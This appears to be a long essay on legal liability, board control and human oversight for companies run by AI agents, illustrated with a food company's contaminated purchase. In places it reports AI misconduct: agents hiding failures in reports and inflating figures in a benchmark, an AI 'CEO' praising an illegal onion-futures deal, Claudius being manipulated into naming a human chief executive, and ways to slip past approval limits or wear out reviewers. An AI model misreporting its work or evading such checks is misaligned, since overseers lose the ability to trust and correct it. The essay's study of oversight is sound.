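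Chesterman notes that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have used the peculium as an analogy for AI. A modern version might let a company register a fund for its AI purchasing agent. Suppliers could look up the balance before agreeing to a deal, and the agent would not need legal personality.

This would suit suppliers better than injured strangers, because suppliers can refuse to deal if the fund is too small. Roman law treated injuries separately. If a slave stole or damaged something, the master had to pay the full penalty or hand the slave over to the victim. Handing over a copy of an AI agent would not compensate the victim.

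Capping liability for injuries could make matters worse. A supermarket chain with $500 million now could lose the whole $10 million if its purchasing agent chooses a dangerous supplier, so it has good reason to make the check. If the law capped its liability at a $1 million fund, the chain would have no more reason to do so than the food company does.

### One LLC for each AI agent

Companies can already get much of this protection by putting each AI agent in its own LLC. In *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, Crawford (2026) recommends this to most people who run two or more agents. Crawford says an AI agent can guide its operator through forming an LLC and opening a bank account in about 15 minutes. The essay appears on the website of Meow, which sells the service.

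Crawford gives three reasons for putting each AI agent in its own LLC. The accounts are easier to read, a hacked agent can spend only what its LLC holds, and a customer who sues over one agent's mistake normally cannot reach money held by the other LLCs. The first two effects hurt nobody, but the third leaves victims with any losses the agent's LLC cannot pay.

Suppose the owner of the food company has ten such brands, each with its own AI agent and $1 million in assets. If one company owns them all, it has $10 million at stake, and checking a risky supplier pays. If each brand has its own LLC, each LLC has only $1 million at stake and skips the check because it no longer pays. Customers harmed by one brand can then collect up to $1 million instead of $10 million, even though the same person owns all ten brands.

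Splitting up a business this way is not normally enough for a court to pierce the veil. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. Its owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. The state's highest court held that the companies' lack of assets was not enough to make him personally liable. The pedestrian would have had to show that the owner was running the business in his personal capacity, for example by moving money in and out of the companies as he pleased. California's courts give more weight to a lack of capital. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), which concerned a girl who drowned in a public pool, the state's Supreme Court said that owners who take an active part in a company and give it too little capital can be personally liable.

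Crawford warns that an owner can also lose protection by mixing the LLCs' money or trading under the wrong name. AI agents could help avoid these mistakes by keeping careful, separate accounts. But under the arrangement in the essay, the LLCs can also send their revenue to the parent company as often as the operator likes. An LLC that transfers its revenue every night may have almost nothing left when a customer sues. A court could order the parent to return payments that left the LLC unable to pay its debts, and the pattern of transfers would be evidence that the LLC never had enough capital.

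Crawford cites no court ruling on LLCs arranged this way. If one AI system ran all ten food brands and moved cash between them whenever one ran short, the sick customers could argue that the ten LLCs were really a single business. If a court accepted that argument, as some American courts do, the customers would have a claim on the other nine LLCs and their $9 million.

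## What a board can do without a chief executive to dismiss

Compensating the victims of a bad decision doesn't deal with whoever made it. In an ordinary company, the board can dismiss the chief executive, which may remove a poor decision-maker, warn the next one to be careful, show investors that the company will change, and give the public somebody to blame. The board of an AI-run company can switch off an AI agent, but this serves the first of these purposes much better than the other three.

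### How often boards dismiss, and what they gain

Companies seldom admit that they have dismissed a chief executive, so researchers have to infer it. Older studies relied on press reports and the executive's age, and typically classed between 13% and 21% of departures as forced. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, instead assumed that departures from the best-performing firms had nothing to do with performance, and attributed any higher rate at other firms to poor performance. Their main sample covered 2,977 American firms from 1993 to 2011. In a typical year, about 8% of chief executives left firms in the top tenth for stock returns and about 18% left firms in the bottom tenth, so more than four in five stayed even at the worst performers. Jenter and Lewellen attributed between 38% and 55% of all departures to poor performance, depending on the statistical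 model.

exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) gives more recent figures, covering 2,705 chief executive departures from America's 3,000 largest listed companies since 2017. The research firm scores each departure on signs that it was forced, such as short notice and a falling share price. It counts about a third as forced over the whole period, and 39.8% in 2025. Only about 1.6% of the departures involved allegations of misconduct.

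Whether dismissing a manager helps a firm recover is harder to establish, because a firm will probably do better after a terrible year whoever runs it. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002) models a firm's performance as π = q + ε, where q is the manager's quality and ε is luck. Under its "improved management" hypothesis, boards replace low-quality managers with better ones. Under its "scapegoat" hypothesis, all managers are equally good, and boards dismiss the unlucky ones because nobody would work hard without the threat of dismissal. Both hypotheses predict better results after a dismissal, since very bad luck rarely lasts.

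To separate quality from luck, the researchers compared each firm with others that had been performing about as well, usually in the same industry. They studied 1,344 changes of chief executive at large American firms between 1971 and 1994, and classed 16% as forced. From the year before a forced change to the third year after it, operating income as a share of assets rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points more than at the comparison firms. For a firm with $2.3 billion in assets, the median in the sample, that is about $30 million a year. Huson and colleagues concluded that the new managers really were better. But the median gain after forced changes was indistinguishable from zero, and voluntary departures also led to an average gain of 0.9 points, so the arrival of a new person may matter more than the dismissal.

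Boards also dismiss chief executives for events outside the executives' control. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015) examined 3,365 changes of chief executive from 1993 to 2009 and found that a fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the chance of a forced departure. *Does Firing a CEO Pay Off?* (2018) found that firms' investments improved more after a dismissal if the board was more independent.

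There is less evidence that dismissal prevents further wrongdoing. *Meet the new boss*, a student thesis on large American firms between 2000 and 2024, found that dismissing the chief executive did not significantly reduce repeat violations. One thesis is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because a new chief executive often inherits the same staff, targets and procedures.

### AI systems in the top job

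In an early comparison between humans and an AI, 344 students and bank executives each ran a simulated car company between February and July 2024, trying to maximise its market value for as long as they could avoid dismissal by a virtual board. GPT-4o then played the same game. According to *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs?* (2024), by Hamza Mudassir and three colleagues, it beat the best human players on nearly every measure. But the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the top students, because GPT-4o had pursued growth so hard that it could not cope with a shock modelled on the Covid-19 pandemic. The executives made the same mistake and were also dismissed sooner than the students.

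The article compared GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, with only four people, the two best students and two executives. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) notes that Mudassir's own firm designed the game. The result is still interesting because the task included the threat of dismissal, and that threat did not make GPT-4o or the executives cautious enough.

In a test closer to real business, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent called Claudius, based on Claude models, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money and sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For a second phase, they gave it newer models, better tools and an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius then gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient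 treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks, possibly, in Anthropic's words, "in spite of the CEO".

Trials in 2026 have mostly used simulations, which are easier to repeat. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), eleven models managed a company's finances, and only 16% of runs lasted the full 132 simulated months. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had models run a software startup for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million in cash. Three of them, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, finished with more than that, at least in their best runs. All the models did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules. Three months later, *CEO Arena* (2026) simulated companies competing with one another. A rule-following program ranked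 fourth, behind three of the eight AI models tested, and never went bankrupt in its 24 runs.

These results suggest that the best models are getting better at running simulated companies, but the simulations differ too much to show a trend, and newer models have come out since. The results also suggest that a board could respond to losing confidence in its company's AI agent by handing routine decisions to a program with fixed rules, much as it might appoint an interim chief executive.

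### Removing the decision-maker

A board can remove an AI agent within minutes, without severance pay or a lawsuit. Deciding exactly what to remove is harder, because an agent's choices depend on the underlying model, the instructions it receives, the data and tools it can use, and the limits on what it may do. Any of these could have caused a failure, and switching off the agent does not show which. It also does not reverse what the agent has already done, such as signing a contract or shipping food.

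If the trouble began after an update, the board can ask the vendor to restore the previous version. Its old faults will return too, as they would with a reinstated chief executive, but newer models are not always better. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on a business-school exercise in which a battery company divides its research budget between an established technology and a new one. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average score of 249 MBA students. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all released later in 2025, scored below both the students and those earlier models, partly because they put too much into the established technology.

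Narrowing the agent's authority is often safer than replacing it. Claudius could research suppliers but had no access to a payment system, so it had to ask a human before buying anything. A food company could similarly let its agent reorder from approved suppliers but require a person to approve new ones. This would slow only the rare decisions where a mistake could make people ill.

Changing the instructions can also work. Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before giving a quote. This raised prices and lengthened waits but made the quotes more realistic. Instructions can cause failures too, as the board's policy of putting cost first did in the toner experiment. A board that issued such a policy would need to withdraw it before blaming the model.

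### Why a replacement may repeat the error

Two AI agents with different names and job titles can be the same model, which makes them more alike than two human managers who trained at the same business school. Seymour Cash was meant to correct Claudius, but they ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected, and Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

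A new agent based on the same model with the same instructions has the same managerial quality (Huson and colleagues' q) as the old one. Results would probably still improve after a very bad year, because luck would return to normal. A board could easily mistake this improvement for proof that the new agent was better, and leave the fault in place until the next disaster.

Switching to another developer's model may help. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tested how five models reallocate a company's resources and found that their failures varied by model and situation. A tendency to stick with an existing plan helped in ambiguous situations but hurt when the company needed to reverse course. However, Allen and McDonald found a similar bias towards the established technology in models from three rival developers, so a board that switches may still get the same judgment.

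A board can test whether a new agent would repeat the old agent's failure by reconstructing the situation and presenting variations of it to the new agent hundreds of times, which would be impossible with a human candidate. If the new agent would approve a dangerous supplier in 1 of every 100 such decisions, the board would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 trials, since the chance of seeing none is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

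A board could also look for faults that have not caused trouble yet. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run farms, roasters and retailers in a simulated coffee trade, and tested whether pressure to meet performance targets led them to inflate their figures. A board could run a similar test before letting an agent report its own results. Such tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for, so an agent could still surprise the board, as a human chief executive can.

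### Deterring the next mistake

Dismissal deters a human chief executive because they would lose salary and reputation, and might struggle to find another job. There is no good evidence that switching off one AI agent makes its successor more careful. The successor might not know about the shutdown unless somebody mentioned it in the successor's instructions. The board therefore has to direct its warnings at people and companies that have something to lose.

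The board can end the vendor's contract. A developer that loses customers after its agents cause harm has a reason to improve the agents. But a large developer will hardly notice losing one small food company, and the food company may suffer more than the developer if its records and ordering system depend on the vendor's software. The threat is more credible if the contract lets the customer leave quickly with its data, or withhold part of the fee until the agent has performed safely for a year.

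The board could also dismiss the executive who deployed the agent. This makes sense if that person chose the system, decided how much authority to give it and ignored warnings. Dismissal would also give the next executive a reason to test an agent and limit its powers. But it would be unfair to dismiss someone who had the title of supervisor but no real power to stop the agent, and doing so would mostly teach other managers to avoid that job.

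If no executive made those choices, the directors did. Research on dismissals of human chief executives suggests that shareholders already hold directors partly responsible for a chief executive's failure. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid, 2025) examines forced departures at large and mid-sized American firms between 2003 and 2017, and how shareholders then voted on those firms' directors at other companies where they held seats. After a dismissal, shareholders at the other companies withheld more votes from these directors, an increase of nearly 20% over the average. This happened where the dismissal pointed to a board failure, such as poor monitoring or the lack of a succession plan.

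Directors who give an AI agent control without monitoring it or preparing a replacement would be making very similar mistakes to directors who fail to monitor a chief executive or plan for a successor. Shareholders could vote them out, but only at companies with outside shareholders. A sole owner may also be a director, and nobody else can vote that person out.

### Reassuring investors and taking the blame

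In *Of Scapegoats and Signals*, Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015) studied how investors reacted when companies replaced their chief executive after a serious misstatement of their finances. The reaction was positive, at 3.85%, when the successor came from outside the company. It was worst when the board appointed an interim chief executive or named no successor.

Nobody seems to have measured how investors react when a company replaces an AI agent. If they react as they do to human successions, they would react badly to an announcement that said only that the board had switched off the agent. A board would do better to name a human to run the business in the meantime, explain what went wrong and say when it expects to decide on a permanent replacement. Announcing a new model would be less convincing than announcing an outside executive whose record investors know, because the model may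 have no record of running a real company.

The public's wish to blame somebody is harder to satisfy. Connelly, Ketchen and colleagues observe in *Investor Perceptions of CEO Successor Selection* that shareholders expect a company's leaders to answer for misconduct, even if they had no direct part in it. Human chief executives can therefore be useful to a company even when the failure was not their fault, because they can apologise and resign.

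Having no chief executive to dismiss could be an advantage. A board that cannot close the matter with a dismissal may have to explain which check was missing and how it has fixed that. But it could instead announce that it has deleted the agent, which is easy and looks decisive. Victims would have good reason to distrust a company that did this, particularly if the deletion destroyed evidence of what had happened.

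### AI systems with the title of chief executive or director

A few organisations have given an AI system a senior job title. The Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft named a system called Tang Yu the "rotating CEO" of a subsidiary in 2022. Two years later, Tang Yu won a Chinese award for the best virtual employee of the year, according to Korn Ferry's *The CEO's Hidden Helper* (2026). The title did not make Tang Yu an officer in law, because Chinese company law bars anyone without full legal capacity from being a director or senior manager, and software has no legal capacity. The subsidiary's human directors and managers kept the legal powers and duties.

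*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director in October 2025. Calling SKAI a director does not make it a legal person, so it cannot owe the fund a director's duties or pay damages for breaching them. If its vote decided a close question, the losing side could argue that the vote was invalid. Unless Kazakh law makes an exception, the safest reading is that SKAI's vote is advice to the human directors, who remain responsible for the result.

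The small shop in Anthropic's office had a similar arrangement, although nobody claimed that its AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, held a legal office. While staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, one of them persuaded Claudius that an employee named Mihir had won, and Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The humans overseeing the project had held the real authority throughout, so they were able to take back control and give the role to Seymour Cash.

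Korn Ferry, an executive recruitment firm, quotes its head of AI strategy as saying that "the buck stops with a person, not an agent". This is currently true under company law.

### Why the directors remain answerable

Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. An AI agent therefore cannot sit on the board, though it can run the business from day to day. The rule does not cover LLCs, whose members can largely choose their own form of management. Enforcement may also be lax, since Delaware accepted LoPucki's filing for a corporation managed by an LLC instead of a board.

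Directors may delegate a great deal. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder claimed that a board had given up its powers by promising its chief executive a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected the claim, but confirmed that directors cannot hand over the duties central to managing the company. By analogy, a board could let an AI agent choose suppliers, set prices and hire staff. Its legal position would be much weaker if it adopted a rule that nobody could override the agent, or approved the agent's recommendation on a merger without reading it.

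Under the business judgment rule, courts will not normally second-guess a decision that turns out badly if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Petrin warns that the rule may not protect directors who leave their thinking to an AI system, because a court could find that they were not properly informed. They may not know what data the system used, whether that data was complete, or which alternatives it considered. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from experts, but Petrin thinks AI tools fall outside this provision.

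He suggests that directors follow similar conditions anyway by choosing the AI system with reasonable care, asking it only about things within its competence, and using its advice in good faith. They must also examine the advice critically. Refusing to use AI could eventually be a breach too, in areas such as compliance where it becomes common and clearly improves results. A board that monitored 50,000 purchases a year by reading a few invoices might then struggle to explain why it had not used software to look for anomalies.

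Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (March 2026) applied another part of Delaware law to AI. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to the board, and must not consciously ignore what it reports. The standard is easy to meet, because directors are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, such as having no reporting system at all. A company can also protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

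The duty has become somewhat stricter for risks that are central to the business. In the leading case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and a shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular procedure for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. Managers had dealt with food safety and inspectors had visited the plants, but that did not excuse a board that had made no effort to monitor the risk itself.

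The same reasoning applies when an AI agent runs the company, and the board's failure is arguably more obvious. Blue Bell's directors could at least say they had trusted experienced human managers to tell them about a serious problem. Directors of an AI-run company know that an agent may not recognise one, so they have more reason to decide in advance what it must report and to whom.

### From outside liability to directors' duties

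Courts have said little about how directors should supervise AI. Petrin proposes looking at what courts have required of companies that harmed outsiders and inferring from those cases what a careful board would do, an approach he calls "outside in".

The Air Canada decision treated a chatbot's error as the airline's own, so directors should treat an AI agent's errors as their organisation's and try to reduce them. The lawsuits over chatbots and self-driving cars show that boards should consider physical and psychological harm before deployment. Once other companies have lost cases over a kind of harm, directors can no longer say they had no warning. After an American jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what their boards would now do with that fact.

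It is less clear how much a board may let an AI system decide. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider an algorithm's assessment of an offender, but only if a human made the final decision on the sentence. Petrin thinks *Mobley v. Workday* may be more permissive, because the judge objected to the alleged discrimination and not to delegating hiring decisions to software. Petrin may be reading too much into the case. The judge was deciding whether applicants could sue the vendor, and nobody had asked her whether an employer's directors were right to delegate.

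In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026), an Australian federal judge had no objection to directors using AI and suggested it could help them get through long board papers. But the judge said that technology "cannot displace judgment" and that a summary is no substitute for careful reading. The judge also said boards should adopt a formal policy on AI instead of tolerating its unofficial use. These remarks were not necessary to decide the case, so other judges need not follow them.

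In the long run, Petrin expects legal responsibility to depend less on what individual managers decided and more on the systems they set up. As AI takes over more decisions, directors would become stewards who answer for the testing, limits and reporting lines around it. This would suit AI-run companies, where a director may have had nothing to do with a disastrous purchase but could have insisted on a check. But he also expects personal liability to matter less. If directors stop worrying about lawsuits and there is no chief executive to dismiss, very few people in the company will face personal consequences for bad decisions.

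### The food company's first day

Suppose the food company is a Delaware corporation, and its owner sits on the board with two other people. When they learn that customers are ill, they can do most of what a human chief executive would do, including recalling the food, stopping production with the contaminated ingredient and warning shops. American food law normally gives the company 24 hours to report a serious danger to the Food and Drug Administration. The board should also tell the company's insurer and appoint a named person to take over purchasing.

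The directors should immediately withdraw the AI agent's power to spend money, but not delete the agent. Its logs, instructions and exact model version are evidence, and the developer may retire that version within months. The directors should also check every other supplier the agent approved. An agent that ignores safety records for one ingredient has probably ignored them for others, whereas a human buyer who missed one certificate might just have been tired.

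The board does not have to replace the agent immediately. In the meantime, the company could return to its previous supplier, use fixed rules to reorder from other approved suppliers, and test a new agent on the decision the old one got wrong. If the board bought another agent based on the same model that afternoon, it could announce quick action, but the new agent could choose another unsafe supplier by the end of the week.

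The directors could tell the victims when the supplier changed, how much money the company saved and which safety records the agent had looked at, if this is in the logs. They could explain that a human now approves every new supplier. They could not honestly claim to know why the agent made its choice, even if it gave a reason when asked. They would also have to admit that the company has $1 million to meet claims of $10 million, unless its insurance covers the rest.

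The victims would probably ask who had allowed software to buy food without approval. If the board had never discussed food safety or asked for reports on the agent's purchases, *Marchand* suggests that the directors could face a claim. That claim would belong to the company, and its owner would be unlikely to bring it against themselves. But if the company went bankrupt, a trustee could sue the directors and divide the proceeds among the creditors, including the sick customers. Some of the missing $9 million might come from the directors' savings, or from their insurance if it had no exclusion for AI.

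One of the directors could also resign, which would give the victims something closer to the dismissal of a chief executive. A resignation would mean more if it came from one of the two outside directors than from the owner, who would still hold all the shares and could choose the replacement.

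## Whether human owners and supervisors keep real control

If every director of the food company resigned, its owner could choose new ones. Proposals such as the A-corp rely on an owner like this, because someone who profits from a business has a reason to watch over it. Economists developed this reasoning decades ago for companies with human managers.

### The economic case for an owner

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered two people lifting a crate into a lorry together. Nobody can tell from the result how hard each one lifted, so both have a reason to slack. Someone could watch them, but the watcher might slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed making the watcher the residual claimant, who keeps what is left after the others are paid and so loses money by watching carelessly. The watcher also needs the power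 to replace members of the team, because detecting slacking does little good if the slacker stays.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart gave a different reason in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). No contract covers everything. A bakery's lease on an oven may say who pays for repairs but not whether the bakery can run it at night, and the oven's owner decides whatever the lease leaves open. Grossman and Hart called this power residual control and defined ownership as having it. Who holds it affects how hard people work. An insurance agent has more reason to look after clients if the agent, rather than the employer, owns the client list.

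On this theory, an owner should have more control over an AI manager than over a human one. Nobody can own a human manager, who can resign, refuse an order or take what they know to a rival. An AI agent can't resign, so in this respect it is more like equipment than an employee.

But the food company probably licenses its AI agent from a developer rather than owning it. The developer decides whatever the licence leaves open, such as when to update the model or retire an old version. An update could change how the agent weighs price against safety without anyone at the company making a decision. The developer therefore holds part of the residual control over the manager, though it has no share in the company's profits. The company could insist on notice of updates, or run a downloadable model on its own machines and maintain it itself.

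Passive owners also have less to go on than Alchian and Demsetz's watcher, who stands beside the lorry. They mostly see the accounts, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. In the earlier example, switching to the cheaper supplier saved the food company $100,000 but carried a 5% chance of contamination, so nineteen times out of twenty the accounts would have made the switch look like good management.

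Owners with small stakes also have little reason to check. Suppose a check costs $100 of somebody's time and raises profit by $1,000. A sole owner who makes the check gains $900, but an investor with 5% of the shares spends $100 to gain $50. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described in 1932 how shareholders of large American companies had lost control to their managers for similar reasons. AI adds a new problem, because an owner who does check may not understand what they see. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe records of AI agents' work as long, dense and spread over many components, and say that in practice nobody may be able to answer a question as simple as why an agent changed its plan.

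### Five ways to keep people involved

Several schemes would put a human between the AI agent and the outside world, or hold a human accountable for what the agent does. The schemes differ in who acts, when, and what that person knows.

| Scheme | Who acts | On what information | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above a limit | An approver in the company | The action the AI agent proposes | Before the action, in minutes or days |
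| Named executive | The executive, then a regulator | Reports the executive asked for, then an investigation | Controls in advance; penalties after years |
| Article 14 oversight | A trained person chosen by the deployer | What the system shows its overseer | While the system runs |
| Logs open to audit | An auditor, insurer or regulator | The record of what the AI agent did | Days to months afterwards |
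| Power to stop | The owner or board | Usually a complaint or news of harm | Minutes, once they decide |

An approval limit works like a junior buyer's signing authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions in Amazon's product for building AI agents. In one, a person accepts or rejects the proposed action. In the other, the agent hands the task back so that a person can change the details or add information before it goes ahead. The second takes longer but makes it harder to approve something without reading it.

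A limit based only on money is easy to get around, even by accident. An AI agent that needs approval for orders above $10,000 could place three orders of $9,000 without it. The approver also relies on what the agent includes in its request, and outsiders may try to exploit this. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that could wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

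The model for a named executive is Britain's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. After the financial crisis, regulators could fine a bank but struggled to show which executive was to blame. Banks now have to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine the manager, but only if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

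One case under the regime resembles handing a business to somebody else's software. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that another firm had built, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In April 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its supplier properly. A fine imposed five years later can't limit the damage, so its value lies in deterring other executives from similar failures. For an AI-run company, the statement might name one person as responsible for everything its AI agents buy. But outside finance there is usually no regulator that approves managers and keeps such statements, so a legislature would have to create one or give the job to an existing agency.

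### Article 14 and its new start date

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, disregard or reverse them, and intervene. They must also stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

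These rules do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but on June 16 Parliament voted to postpone them (European Parliament, 2026). The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, including Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. When the timeline was last updated, in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems.

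Whether Article 14 applies depends on the list of high-risk uses as well as the dates. The list would cover an AI agent that hires shop staff, as Luna did in San Francisco. Choosing a food company's suppliers is not on the list, so Article 14 would normally not apply to the purchase that made the customers ill.

### Logs and the power to stop

Logs help only if somebody reads them. An auditor who checks them once a year can establish what happened and who should pay, but a bookkeeper who gets a weekly list of unusual actions may be in time to cancel an order. Even a complete log can mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents may write reports that hide failures, so auditors also need records from outside the agent, such as bank payments and delivery notes.

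An owner's power to stop the company works faster than the other schemes once somebody uses it, but most owners will learn that something is wrong only after the harm has begun. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not authorise an AI agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority, because these precautions are available and the agent can do large-scale harm with no human reviewing its work.

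Some interventions to stop an AI agent can be automatic. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a second AI program checks each action and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a human for approval. A company could use a similar rule to suspend a purchasing agent that kept proposing suppliers without safety certificates.

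### How carefully people check

All five schemes assume that people look at what they are supposed to supervise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of these requests are harmless and users should approve them, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment reported in the same article, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%, only about half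 a percentage point more than the checker alone.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing human approval with its own checker, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. An owner with $1 million at risk might read more carefully. Still, the testers' attention fell during a session even though their stake didn't change, which suggests that repetition itself reduces attention.

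Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, a much higher share than for permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste. But a plan comes up once and concerns the purpose of the work, whereas permission requests may come up dozens of times a day. A company would probably get more from its approver by asking about a few important decisions than about every order.

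Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions with its AI agents. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That works well for mistakes that are easy to see, but less well for hidden ones, such as a contaminated ingredient that nobody notices until someone tests it or falls ill.

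In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct code, code with an obvious failure, or code with a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily spotted the obvious failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident in their work. Many had run general checks that could not have exposed the defect. In separate interviews, regular AI users described checking less once a system had performed well for a while, and one said they did not look at much of what it was doing "unless it is not working".

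Better displays may not be enough to help people catch an AI agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading an agent's step-by-step record missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

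### When people don't defer to AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

The bias is not universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on a task where an AI system gave advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the public in 3.9%, and both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. This analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which people could see the correct answer for themselves, as a buyer reading a safety certificate usually can't.

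A person's stake and expertise also seem to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence of it. This supports Alchian and Demsetz's view that the person watching should have something to lose. It also suggests that an experienced buyer with a reason to care would be better at approving purchases than the passive owner.

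That buyer may get worse at the job over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who stop doing a task lose the skill they need to judge it, and those who learn it alongside an AI agent may never acquire that skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training overseers to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and having them regularly do some of the work themselves.

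Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming or laboratory tasks. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real work. Approving suppliers could be easier than approving commands, because there are fewer decisions and more time for each.

### People who delegate to AI cheat more

Supervisors can also misuse their control. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on whether people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported each result. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen.

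In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some gave the program exact rules, such as "if the roll is two, report two". Others chose an honest, partly honest or dishonest set of past reports to train it. The rest turned a dial with seven settings between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate at all, and the results were very similar.

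| How the rolls were reported | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a program following exact rules | About 75% |
| By a program trained on chosen data | About 50% |
| By a program with a goal set on the dial | About 15% |

The last figure is easy to misread because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned the dial at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But people did not choose at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those with the dial cheated as much as possible. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without asking for it.

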